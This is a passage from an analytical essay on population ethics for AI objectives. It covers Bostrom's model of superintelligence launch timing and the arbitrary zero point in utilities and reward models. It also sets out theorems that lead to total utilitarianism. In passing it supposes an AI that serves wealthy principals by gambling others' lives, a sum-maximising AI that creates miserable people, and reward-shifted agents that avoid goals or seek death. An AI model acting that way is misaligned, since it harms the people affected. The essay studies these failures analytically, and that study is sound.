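The 97.1% limit depends mostly on the assumption about lifespan. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise only to 98.6%. If people gained only 20 years instead of 1,360, and the quality of life stayed the same, it would fall to 33%.

A simple extension, not in Bostrom's paper, shows how much leaving out future generations affects the result. Suppose that if humanity survives, people not yet born will live a total of F years for every person now alive, whether or not anyone launches superintelligence. Launching is then better if (1 − x)(1,400 + F) exceeds 40 + F, and the limit on x becomes 1,360/(1,400 + F).

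| Future people's life-years per living person (F) | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 0 (only existing people count) | 97% |
| 1,000 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14% |

If the population kept its present size, another million years of human history would give an F of nearly a million. These figures assume that humanity would otherwise survive, and the limits would be higher if it faced other serious dangers that superintelligence could remove. But counting future generations also strengthens the case for waiting for a safer launch. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003), written from the impersonal perspective, showed that even very long delays could be best if they lowered existential risk.

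Counting only existing people also affects the value of long lives. *Life Extension versus Replacement* (2008) discusses theories on which the choice between extending people's lives and replacing them with new people depends only on which produces more welfare. On these theories, if every year of life is equally good, 1,400 more years for a living person are worth no more than 40 more years for that person followed by 34 new people who live 40 years each. If only existing people count, those 34 lives are worth nothing, so extending the one life is better.

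### Waiting for a safer launch

In practice, people could also delay a launch while safety research reduced the risk. Bostrom's next model has a risk that starts at p₀ and falls at a constant rate r, so that a launch after t years has a probability p₀e^(−rt) of killing everyone. Waiting has a cost, because people go on dying at the old rate in the meantime. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

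t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

years, or immediately if this is negative. With some rearranging, the rule is to launch as soon as the risk is no higher than (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, this level is about 19%. Someone who cared only about existing people's life expectancy would therefore launch while there was still almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, although a few more years of research would have made the launch safer.

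Bostrom also tries discounting, in which people care less about a year of life the later it comes. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted on a discussion forum gives the best delays with and without it. This is a selection:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the start | Best delay without discounting | Best delay with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | None | Never launch |
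| 1% | 50% | None | 29.1 years |
| 1% | 95% | 31.4 years | 92.9 years |
| 10% | 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A commenter who recreated the model found the error, and the formula confirms the correction.)

Delays are longest when the risk is high and safety research lowers it slowly. Waiting is of little use if research makes hardly any progress, and a short wait is enough if progress is fast. The model does not postpone the launch forever, because the level of risk at which to launch stays the same from year to year while the actual risk falls towards it. One commenter had worried that it would, since each year's population would again have 40 years to lose.

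Discounting makes the largest difference when safety progress is slow. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, while an expected 40 years are worth about 18. A successful launch is then less than twice as valuable as never launching, instead of 35 times as valuable. In the choice between launching now and never, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%. However, discounting can have the opposite effect if life after the launch would be much better, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

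Caring less about the future makes people in the model more cautious about extinction because the model contains no future generations. Existing people risk their next few decades for the sake of centuries that come later, and discounting reduces the value of those centuries more than that of the decades. If future generations counted too, discounting would also reduce the loss from their never being born.

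Bostrom's more detailed models include a burst of rapid safety progress once the system exists and researchers can study it directly. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, the system would be ready in five years, the initial risk is 20%, and research reduces that risk by 10% a year until then. If the developers could work faster, it would be best to launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

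### Which existing people benefit

Bostrom points out that, other things being equal, the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch than other existing people, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Under his model, with 3% discounting, someone who expects to live another ten years is better off with an immediate launch than with none if the risk is below about 76%. For someone with 70 years left, the limit is about 31%. At a risk of 50%, an AI that served only its owner's interest in a longer life would therefore launch for the first person but not for the second.

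It also matters who would receive the new medicine. A commenter on the forum version asked why the model gives everyone a longer life, when perhaps only billionaires would get one. Without discounting, if 1% of people gained the full 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the average would rise to 53.6 years and the limit would fall from 97% to 25%. But the limit would still be 97% for anyone sure of being in the 1%. If those people cared only about themselves, an AI that did what they wanted might take risks that were bad for existing people on average. This conflict is between a principal and other living people, so even a presentist would object to the AI's decision.

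Other commenters complained that the model treats death as the worst possible result, even though a few powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. This would harm people alive now, so a person-affecting view should count it too.

### Objections to leaving out future people

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), called Bostrom's statement that he was adopting a person-affecting perspective a "deniability clause". In his view, it lets Bostrom disown reckless recommendations as mere results of a calculation, even though Bostrom chose to publish this analysis first and postpone the one from the impersonal perspective, and is responsible for that choice. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But he states some conclusions without the qualification, such as that developing superintelligence is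 more like risky surgery than Russian roulette. The surgery comparison works only if nobody but the patient is at risk, and from the impersonal perspective a failed launch also prevents every later generation from existing.

Häggström's second complaint is that Bostrom measures people's welfare and mostly ignores their preferences. Bostrom discusses people's concern for others, but only for others who are alive now. He suggests that its effects may roughly cancel out, since the old care about the young, who can wait, and the young care about the old, who cannot. Häggström cares about future generations, and Bostrom's calculation omits this preference. Häggström also expects that most ordinary people, if asked, would reject even a 1% risk of death in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this.

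This objection matters for intent alignment because an intent-aligned AI tries to do what its principals want, which may differ from what would lengthen their lives. If Häggström is right about ordinary people, an AI that did what they wanted would refuse nearly all the gambles in Bostrom's tables. Bostrom notes that people's stated preferences may differ from their narrow interests, partly because some care about possible future generations.

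Häggström also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. A vote would protect living people from a reckless developer, but it would protect future generations only as far as the voters cared about them.

A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found a further problem in a footnote, where Bostrom writes that the risk could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. The simplest model therefore treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as a certainty of killing 97% of people while the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The commenter thought most people would find the second option horrible. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because the survivors in the second could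 have descendants.

Both deals do give a living person the same life expectancy. Bostrom replied that the model shows only that a launch at 97% risk would increase life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable, and that it omits, among other things, how benefits are distributed. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance. These are good reasons to think the second deal is worse, but they do not explain what is lost when nobody survives to have descendants, and a model of existing people's life expectancy cannot represent that loss.

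The same commenter tested what would happen if existing people gave up a little life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay for existing people is eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they accepted 10% less, or 1,008 years, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of about 19%. The 10% reduction is arbitrary, and the commenter called the method crude, but it shows that a modest sacrifice could make the launch much safer.

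Another commenter defended the focus on existing people. If more than 10²³ potential people each have significant moral weight, the billions alive today count for almost nothing in comparison, and the commenter rejected any morality with that result. This is a serious objection to giving potential people full weight, but not a reason to give them no weight at all.

In the same online discussion, some critics thought the person-affecting stance was an unsuitable basis for society's decisions. Bostrom replied that societies usually decide on a far narrower basis, since voters and governments put little weight on people who might live thousands of years from now and care relatively little about foreigners alive today. A critic pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste as cases where governments plan for people not yet conceived, and argued that caring less about future people is very different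 from being indifferent to human extinction.

Both may be right about how governments behave, but the critic's distinction matters more for the decision about superintelligence. In the extension of Bostrom's formula, a million future life-years per living person reduced the acceptable risk to 0.14%. If a government gave those years a hundredth of the weight of its own citizens' years, they would count as 10,000, and the acceptable risk would be 12%, still far below 97%. An AI that followed such a government's wishes would need to take that small concern into account, even if nobody had mentioned it when asking the AI to extend people's lives.

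## The missing zero point in utility and reward

The total view needs a zero point, but neither people's preferences nor the comparisons that developers collect to train AI systems provide one. Anyone who builds an objective by adding up utilities has to choose the zero, and that choice can determine whether SMALL or LARGE ranks higher.

### Why preferences leave the zero open

The utilities in Harsanyi's aggregation theorem are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which represent how a consistent person chooses between gambles. We can construct them by assigning 0 to the person's worst outcome and 1 to the best. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If someone is indifferent between a quiet life in the country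 and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the quiet life has a utility of 0.7.

The numbers 0 and 1 were arbitrary, however. With 20 for the worst outcome and 100 for the best, the quiet life would have a utility of 76, and the person would make all the same choices. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state the general rule. If u represents someone's preferences over gambles, so does

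v(x) = a + b × u(x)

for any number a and any positive number b. Preferences therefore leave both the unit and the zero open, just as physics allows people to measure temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Differences between utilities are still meaningful. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, gives the example of four lives at levels 10, 6, 5 and 3. The gap between the first two lives is twice the gap between the last two on every permitted scale. But calling the life at 10 twice as good as the life at 5 is meaningless, because adding 10 to every number turns them into 20 and 15.

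Adding up different people's utilities also requires a common unit, even if the population never changes. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, defends an old proposal to use the smallest difference in welfare that a person can notice as this unit. He argues that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, measured this way, is the same as the subjective welfare that the early utilitarians wanted to add up. He concedes that the zero point remains undefined, but says this is irrelevant when the set of people is fixed. For variable populations, he refers readers to his other work.

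### When the constant decides the ranking

Ng is right about a fixed population. If the same n people live in every option, subtracting k from each person's utility lowers every sum by nk and leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking also stays the same if the constant differs from person to person, because every sum still falls by the same amount.

When the number of people varies, subtracting k from each person's utility takes more from the larger population's total. The sum for SMALL, with ten people at 8, becomes 80 − 10k. The sum for LARGE, with ten people at 7 and twenty at 5, becomes 170 − 30k. The two sums are equal when k is 4.5.

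| Amount subtracted from everyone (k) | SMALL | LARGE | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 170 | LARGE |
| 2 | 60 | 110 | LARGE |
| 4.5 | 35 | 35 | Neither |
| 6 | 20 | −10 | SMALL |

A critical-level view gives the same sums, since an outcome's value on the new scale is N × (Q − k). A designer who subtracts k from each person's utility and then adds up the results has adopted a critical level of k, perhaps without realizing that the shift is an ethical choice.

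Moving the zero down can be worse. Suppose a designer adds 6 to every utility to make the numbers in a dataset positive. A life at −5, which is worse than no life, now counts as 1. SMALL has a sum of 140 on this scale, so a world of 141 people all at −5 ranks above it.

Subtracting a constant k from utility does not change how some objectives rank outcomes. If an objective averages utility across people, every outcome's average falls by k. If it gives each whole outcome a single score, the scores of SMALL and LARGE fall by the same amount. The constant matters when an objective values an outcome by adding up a separate score for each life. The climate-economy model DICE does this, and its utility function contains such a constant.

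### What common normalizations imply

Economists and engineers often rescale utilities for convenience, and each convention for doing so sets a zero point. Suppose that the welfare of possible lives ranges from −10 to 10. The table applies five conventions to SMALL and LARGE.

| Convention | Welfare of a neutral life | SMALL | LARGE | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 0 | 80 | 170 | LARGE |
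| Worst life 0, best life 1 | −10 | 9 | 23.5 | LARGE |
| Worst life −1, best life 0 | 10 | −1 | −6.5 | SMALL |
| Subtract a reference mean of 3 | 3 | 50 | 80 | LARGE |
| Subtract a reference mean of 8 | 8 | 0 | −70 | SMALL |

If the worst possible life scores 0 and the best scores 1, adding a life can never lower the sum. A life at −5 on a scale from −10 to 10 adds 0.25, and the worst possible life adds nothing. An AI that maximised this sum would have a reason to create miserable people whenever this lowered existing people's scores by less than the new lives added.

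The opposite happens when a designer writes utilities as costs, for example by measuring how far each life falls short of an ideal one. Each life then scores at most 0, so adding a life can never raise the sum, and even an excellent life with a single flaw lowers it. A world in which nobody ever lives scores 0, the highest possible total.

Subtracting the mean makes an average life neutral, but the designer must decide which lives to average. If the designer centres each outcome on its own mean, every outcome sums to zero and the objective cannot rank them. A fixed reference mean avoids this and works as a critical level. In the table, a mean of 3 favours LARGE and a mean of 8 favours SMALL, so the ranking could depend on whose lives the reference data includes.

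The first of these conventions, relative utilitarianism, has a long literature. It scales each person's utility so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1, then adds up the results. This offers an answer to the problem of the common unit, since everyone's full range of options counts equally. Karni and Weymark derive it from Harsanyi's premises and an impartiality condition, which says that society should be indifferent when two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. They measure strength on the 0–1 scale and acknowledge that this is a value judgement.

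Like Harsanyi's theorem, this derivation assumes a fixed set of people, so it fails if SMALL and LARGE are the only options. Each of the ten existing people gets 1 in SMALL and 0 in LARGE, but the twenty new people exist in only one of the two, so they have no best and worst option to scale between. A designer would have to count never existing as one of the new people's options, or take a range from a wider set of lives, as in the table.

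The choice of range also causes problems. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, recall the economist Kenneth Arrow's old complaint that adding an option can change people's best or worst outcomes and so reorder the existing options. When the population can vary, adding a terrible option also makes extra people look more valuable. If the worst possible life falls from −10 to −30, the score of a life at −5 rises from 0.25 to 0.625, although nothing about that life has changed.

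Fleurbaey and Zuber also worry about how the 0–1 scale treats risk aversion. At every intermediate level of consumption, a person who dislikes gambles has a higher utility than one who doesn't mind them, so adding the cautious person to the population is always better than adding the other. They find this odd, since risk aversion seems to be a burden. The legal scholar Matthew Adler has proposed a scale that sets the worst option at 0 and the poverty line at 1. No added life can lower total utility on this scale either, but the cautious person is preferable only below the poverty line. Fleurbaey and Zuber prefer to give everyone's utility curve the same height and slope at the poverty line.

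Suppose consumption runs from 0 to 100 and the poverty line is 25. Ann is risk-neutral, so her utility rises in proportion to consumption. Ben is risk-averse, and his utility rises with the square root of consumption.

| Scale | Ann at 16 | Ben at 16 | Ann at 64 | Ben at 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 0, best 1 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Worst 0, poverty line 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 2.56 | 1.60 |
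| Same height (1) and slope at the poverty line | 0.64 | 0.60 | 2.56 | 2.20 |

Only the last scale favours adding Ann at both levels. But matching the curves at the poverty line does not determine what value they should have there. The table uses 1. If a designer used 0 instead, adding anyone who lived in poverty would lower the sum. Even this more careful method therefore needs a separate decision about when a new life is an improvement.

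### The same gap in reward models

Developers usually fit reward models to people's choices between pairs of answers. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which takes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B to be

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the score that the reward model gives an answer. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the probability is about 88%. It is also 88% if they score 103 and 101, or −1 and −3. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, only the gap between the scores matters. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the constant can even differ from one prompt to the next, so the zero is arbitrary for each prompt, and it warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

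Adding a constant to every reward score rarely matters for a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, because the constant cancels as it does in a fixed population. Developers sometimes subtract the running mean of the scores, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the remedies for flaws in reward models. An average answer then scores zero, and the ranking of answers to any one prompt stays the same. The constant would matter if a developer added up scores over conversations or users and let the system influence how many there were. With an average score of 2, the system would gain from having more conversations, but if the developer subtracted 3 from every score, it would gain from having fewer.

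This problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent receives a reward at each step of a task and learns to maximise the total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, examined the usual way of learning rewards from people. A person compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the method assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. If the clips are equally long, adding a constant to every step's reward raises both sums by the same amount, so no number of these comparisons can reveal the constant.

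Adding a constant to every reward matters when the agent can affect how long an episode (one run of the task) lasts. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that must find its way across a grid and receives −1 for each step until it reaches the goal. Reaching the goal in 5 steps earns −5 and taking 20 steps earns −20, so the best policy is to take the shortest route. Adding 2 to every step's reward makes the same routes earn 5 and 20, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. An episode of T steps with an original average reward of m now earns T × (m + 2), which has the same form as the critical-level sum, with steps in place of people.

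The effect also appeared in their experiments. In grid tasks of variable length, the usual method failed badly unless they added a correction, whether the preferences came from people or from a simulation. Knox and colleagues suggest that this weakness may partly explain why researchers so often make every episode the same length. Fixing the length hides the constant, just as fixing the population does.

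*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one correction, which treats an episode that has ended as continuing forever in a state with a reward of 0. A clip can then include time after the end, so people's choices show how the agent's ordinary steps compare with having finished. Knox and colleagues prefer to change the assumption about how people judge, and model a person as preferring the clip whose moves fall less far short of the best ones available. Changing the constant added to every reward can change which moves are best, so these judgements provide some information about it. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences of this kind are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

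*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, and close relatives of it. The probabilities that these agents assign to their next observation can add up to less than one. The paper interprets the shortfall as the chance of death, after which the agent neither observes nor acts. It proves that such an agent behaves as if death brought a reward of 0 forever, although no designer specified that value.

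The range of rewards then determines whether the agent avoids death or seeks it. An agent that knows its environment and receives rewards between 0 and 1 avoids actions that lead to certain death. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that they run from −1 to 0, the agent seeks death, even though it still ranks its possible experiences in the same order. These two ranges correspond to the two conventions in the table of normalizations, with the agent's own future in place of additional people. The theorems concern an idealised agent that no computer could run, but the arithmetic applies to any sum whose number of terms can change.

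### Asking people about their own lives

An obvious candidate for a non-arbitrary zero is the level at which a person would be indifferent between their life and never having existed. Rabinowicz calls this the personal neutral level.

Many philosophers doubt that it makes sense to compare a life with never existing. If Eve's life is better for her than never existing, it seems to follow that never existing would have been worse for her, but if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. Broome avoids such comparisons. Rabinowicz replies that "better for Eve" is a relation between a life, its absence and Eve, and can hold only if Eve exists. Her life can therefore be better for her than never existing, even though she would not have been worse off if she had never existed. He takes the comparison to be about what one ought to prefer for her sake, and observes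 that people sometimes wish, for someone's sake, that the person had never been born.

This reply makes the comparison intelligible, but people's stated preferences may be a poor measure of it. A man whose life was mostly painful may be glad he existed because his children needed him, and a woman with a pleasant life may wish she had never been born because of a crime she committed. Ng distinguishes people's own welfare from their concern for others, and argues that only their own welfare belongs in the sum. On that view, neither person's preference would locate the zero point. Rabinowicz also allows that a whole range of lives may be neither better nor worse for a person than not existing.

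Health economists use a more practical scale, on which a year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. They may ask someone how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with an illness. An answer of six gives each year with the illness a weight of 0.6. States that people consider worse than death receive negative weights. If an AI system for a health service counted births in these units, a child who would live for 80 years at a weight of 0.7 would add 56 to the total.

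But these weights come from asking people who are already alive about continuing to live. Someone who would rather die than spend another year in pain may be very glad to have lived. Another person may want to go on with a life they would not wish on anyone new, because they fear death or have promises to keep. The scale also measures only health, so a healthy prisoner serving a life sentence would score 1 for every year.

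Life satisfaction surveys commonly ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, but they don't define a neutral score, above which a life is worth living. Suppose a policy would add a million people who would each rate their lives at 4. If the neutral score is 0, they add 4 million points to total welfare. If it is 2, they add 2 million, and if it is 5, they subtract 1 million.

A survey could ask directly which score is neutral, but only living people could respond, and those with the worst lives might be the least likely to reply. Respondents may also take "worth living" to mean "worth continuing", which brings back the difficulty with the health scale. Fleurbaey and Zuber argue more generally that satisfaction surveys work only if people's perceptions are comparable. If one person's 4 is another's 6, a single neutral score will be wrong for at least one of them.

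In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a zero point in language models by measuring what they call functional wellbeing, meaning how consistently a model behaves as though some things were good or bad for it. They report a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones, and found that models tried to end the bad ones when they could. The method usefully draws on behaviour as well as words. However, its zero applies to experiences, and a model may want to end one conversation without preferring never to have run. The paper also leaves open whether current systems are conscious, and so whether their wellbeing belongs in a sum of welfare.

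### Asking when a new life improves the world

Broome asks at what level of welfare adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. In *The Neutral Level for Existence* (2004), a chapter of *Weighing Lives*, he argues that there is exactly one such level. It can differ from the level at which a life is neutral for the person who leads it. Bykvist (2007) explains that Broome puts it higher, at a positive level of welfare, so it works as a critical level. Vallentyne notes in *Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics* that Broome also thinks its position is vague.

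Rabinowicz objects to placing the level above zero, because some lives would then be good for the people who lived them and yet make the world worse. He prefers to keep the intuition of neutrality by accepting a range of neutral levels. Adding a person at any level in that range makes the new world incommensurate with the old one, meaning neither is better and they are not equally good.

Broome's main objection to a neutral range is that it is "greedy". In one world, Adam lives at 3 and Eve at 4. In another, Adam, Eve and a third person, Cain, all live at 3. Moving from the first world to the second takes a point from Eve, which is bad, and adds Cain, whose existence is supposed to be neutral, so the change as a whole should be bad. But if 1 and 3 are both in the neutral range, the two worlds are incommensurate, and Cain's neutral life has cancelled out Eve's loss. Rabinowicz defends the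 range despite this. Neither a vague neutral level nor a range gives a designer a single number to use.

Rabinowicz also mentions a zero that doesn't depend on comparing life with non-existence. This zero is what Broome calls a blank life, one with no good or bad experiences, such as a life spent entirely in a coma. A blank life is easier to picture than a barely good one, but it is neutral for the person only if experiences are all that matter to welfare. Somebody who values achievement or friendship might think a lifelong coma much worse than never existing.

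The economists Alyssa Rusonik and Itzhak Gilboa (2025) derive a zero from rankings of whole populations in *Population Ethics: A Position-Based Axiomatic Approach*. They imagine a social planner comparing populations in the far future, before anyone in them has been conceived. A population is a list of how many people occupy each "position", which might be an income, a state of health or an entire life. The planner's ranking must satisfy three conditions:

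- It is complete and transitive, so the planner can compare any two populations and the comparisons do not go round in circles.
- If the planner ranks one population above another, adding the same group of people to both does not change the order. Rusonik and Gilboa call this Union.
- If one population is better than another, enough copies of that improvement can outweigh any other difference. This is the Archimedean condition.

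A ranking satisfies all three if and only if there is a number u(p) for each position p such that the planner ranks populations by the sum of these numbers. The numbers are unique up to multiplication by a positive constant, so the zero is fixed and only the unit is arbitrary.

The planner fixes the zero by comparing populations of different sizes. Adding one person in position p to any society changes the sum by u(p), so u(p) is positive if the planner thinks the addition makes the society better and negative if the planner thinks it makes the society worse. Ranking SMALL against LARGE also constrains the zero. If u rises one for one with welfare, a planner who is indifferent between the two must have a zero at 4.5, and one who prefers LARGE must have a lower zero.

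Rusonik and Gilboa describe the zero as the level at which the planner believes people would be indifferent between existing and not existing. But the theorem requires only that the planner have a ranking. A planner who thinks that barely good lives make the world worse also satisfies the three conditions, and will have a zero above the level that is neutral for the people concerned. Two planners with the same facts can therefore have different zeros, and the method provides no way to determine which is right.

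The conditions are also disputable. Union excludes the average view. One person at 8 has a higher average than three people at 7, but if ten people at 2 join each group, the averages become about 2.5 and 3.2 and the order reverses. The Archimedean condition implies that enough people gaining $100 a month can make up for one person's death. Rusonik and Gilboa call it key to judging where adding up utilities is reasonable, and say that many people would accept such sums in some settings but not others. They concede that completeness is also problematic, but reply that politicians will make these decisions whether or not anyone writes down a ranking.

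A planner's zero therefore can't be an independent basis for a population axiology, because the planner must rank populations to have a zero. The method does identify what ordinary preference data lack, which is comparisons between outcomes with different numbers of people. A developer could ask the people whose choices train a reward model to make such comparisons, and a model that added up scores for separate lives would then learn a zero from their answers. That zero might not be one that any of them holds. If half of them put it at 2 and half at 6, a fitted value of 4 would rank LARGE above SMALL, against the judgement of half of them.

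## How adding up welfare leads to the total view

Once a designer has chosen a zero point, the obvious way to carry out the instruction "maximise expected welfare" is to follow the total view. Doing so takes a position on how many people there should be, although the instruction sounds complete and neutral on that question.

### The steps from the instruction to the total view

An AI with this instruction takes each outcome that an action might lead to, multiplies the outcome's welfare by its probability, and adds up the results. It therefore needs a single number for the welfare in each outcome. A programmer would probably get this number with a loop that goes through the people in the outcome and adds each one's welfare to a running total. The value of an action is then

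V = p₁W₁ + p₂W₂ + …

where p₁ is the probability of the first outcome and W₁ is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives in it.

Suppose one action is certain to lead to SMALL, where ten people live at welfare level 8. Another has an even chance of leading to LARGE, where those ten live at 7 and twenty new people live at 5, and otherwise leaves only the ten, at 4. The first action scores 80. The second scores half of 170 plus half of 40, which is 105, so the AI chooses it, although all ten existing people are sure to end up worse off than under the first.

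The loop does three things that a designer could have done differently:

1. It adds up the welfare of whoever exists in the outcome, instead of working from one list of people for every outcome.
2. It skips anyone who does not exist in the outcome, which is the same as giving them 0.
3. It gives a person's welfare the same value whoever else exists and however well off they are.

The third property is separability, which means that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to how the objective ranks the options. Parfit thought that research into ancient Egypt could not be relevant to whether a couple should have a child. On the average view it is relevant, because the Egyptians' welfare helps determine whether the child would raise or lower the average.

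The table shows how the value of an outcome changes when one person at welfare 5 joins ten existing people and leaves them unaffected.

| View | Ten people at 8 | Ten people at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | +5 | +5 |
| Average | −0.27 | +0.18 |
| Critical level of 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Presentism | 0 | 0 |

Only the average view gives different answers in the two columns, so it is the one view that rejects separability. Critical-level views are separable, but they rank outcomes as if everyone who could have existed but doesn't had a welfare of c rather than 0. With c at 6 and a list of thirty possible people, SMALL scores 200 (80 for the ten who exist and 120 for the twenty who don't), while LARGE scores 170.

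Person-affecting views mostly reject adding up the welfare of everyone who exists in an outcome. Presentism counts only the people who exist now, so it uses the same list of people for every outcome. Necessitarianism counts only the people who will exist whichever option is chosen, so the AI can't assign a value to an outcome until it knows the alternatives. Some versions treat outcomes with different populations as incomparable. On these versions, no single number can represent an outcome's value, so the AI can't calculate expected value by multiplying values by probabilities.

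### Extending Harsanyi's theorem to variable populations

A programmer may add up welfare out of habit, but there are also arguments for doing so. Harsanyi's theorem leads to a sum only for a fixed list of people. Later theorems add premises about existence and reach a sum for populations of any size.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2003), in *Harsanyi’s social aggregation theorem*, work with prospects, having studied lotteries over varying populations in 1998. A prospect specifies who lives, and how well, in each state that the world might turn out to be in. They think it is meaningless to ask how good a prospect is for someone who might not exist, so their premises about individuals apply only to people who live in every state. In plain words, the main ones are:

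- A prospect is as good for a person as their expected welfare.
- Society's ranking of prospects for a given group also maximises the expected value of some function.
- If everyone in the group has the same expected welfare in two prospects, the prospects are equally good.
- It makes no difference which person has which level of welfare.

Together with two more technical conditions, these imply that, for a given group, the prospect with the greater sum of expected welfare is better. They do not determine how to compare different groups, so Blackorby and colleagues add the critical-level population principle. Under this principle, there is a single welfare level c, zero or higher, at which adding a person never changes how a prospect compares with others.

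This principle allows any prospect to be converted into an equally good one in which everyone is sure to exist. In their example, there are two possible states. One person lives in both, with welfare 10 in the first and 20 in the second, while another lives only in the first, with welfare 12. Adding the second person to the second state at level c makes both people sure to exist, so the result for fixed groups applies. This leads to the critical-level view, on which a prospect's value is the expected total of welfare minus c for each person who lives.

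Most of that conclusion is already built into the principle, under which the neutral level does not depend on other people. A second theorem therefore starts from a weaker premise, which allows the level to vary with both the number of other people and their welfare. Blackorby and colleagues prove that the level can vary only with the number of other people.

The proof compares a gamble with a second prospect that gives each person their expected welfare for certain. The two are equally good, and they must remain so after a new person joins each of them at the neutral level. The new person must then have the same expected welfare in both, so the neutral level must be a straight-line function of the others' average welfare. The premise also requires the neutral level to be zero or more. Because average welfare has no upper or lower limit, any sloping line would fall below zero somewhere, so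 the neutral level must be the same whatever the others' average welfare is.

The requirement that the neutral level never be negative excludes the average view. On that view the neutral level is the existing average, which is a linear function of existing welfare, and all the other premises are satisfied. The view violates this requirement only when the average is negative, and few people would want to defend what it implies there. If everyone lives at −5, it counts adding someone at −3 as an improvement, even though the new life is worse than no life.

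A level that varies with the number of people still violates separability. If it is 0 for the first ten people and 6 for everyone after them, SMALL scores 80 and LARGE scores 50. Adding someone with welfare 5 then improves a world of five people but worsens a world of fifty.

Blackorby and colleagues illustrate why the critical level matters with a hypothetical asteroid that astronomers discover in 2100. It will destroy all life on Earth unless a very expensive programme, which has a 50% chance of success, diverts it.

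| Outcome | People who ever live | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 10 billion | 50 | 500 billion |
| Programme succeeds | 20 billion | 40 | 800 billion |
| Programme fails | 10 billion | 35 | 350 billion |

On the total view, the programme has an expected value of 575 billion, which makes it better than doing nothing and letting the asteroid hit. A critical-level view subtracts c for each expected person, which takes 15c billion from the programme and 10c billion from doing nothing, so the programme is better only if c is below 15. On the average view, doing nothing is better, with a score of 50 against 37.5 for the programme.

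### Ann and Bob

*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) rules out the average view without using negative welfare. In its example, Bob is sure to exist and Ann exists only in the first of two equally likely states.

| Option and state | Ann | Bob | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1, first state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
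| Option 1, second state | Does not exist | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Option 2, first state | 1 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Option 2, second state | Does not exist | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Bob has an even chance of a welfare level of 1 or 7 under option 1 and of 1 or 9 under option 2, so option 2 is better for him. The choice makes no difference to Ann. But expected average welfare is 4 under option 1 and 3 under option 2, so an AI that maximised it would choose option 1, which is worse for Bob and better for nobody.

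The central premise of their theorem for variable populations rules out this choice. Roughly, if two prospects differ only for people who are sure to exist, the one that gives some of them better chances and none of them worse is better. Applying this premise does not require comparing a life with non-existence. Another premise is that a prospect is better if its outcome is better in every state. The rest are that society can rank any two certain outcomes, that it does not matter who has which welfare, that small changes in welfare do not cause jumps in the ranking, and that adding a person is neutral in at least one case.

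These premises imply separability. Suppose a group of people could fare in either of two ways, U or V, and that V is better if they are alone but U is at least as good if some unaffected strangers also exist. Suppose also that the strangers exist only if a fair coin lands heads. It would then be better if the group had U on heads and V on tails than V on heads and U on tails. But everyone in the group is sure to exist and has the same chances either way, so the two prospects must be equally good. The unaffected strangers therefore can't change the ranking of U and V.

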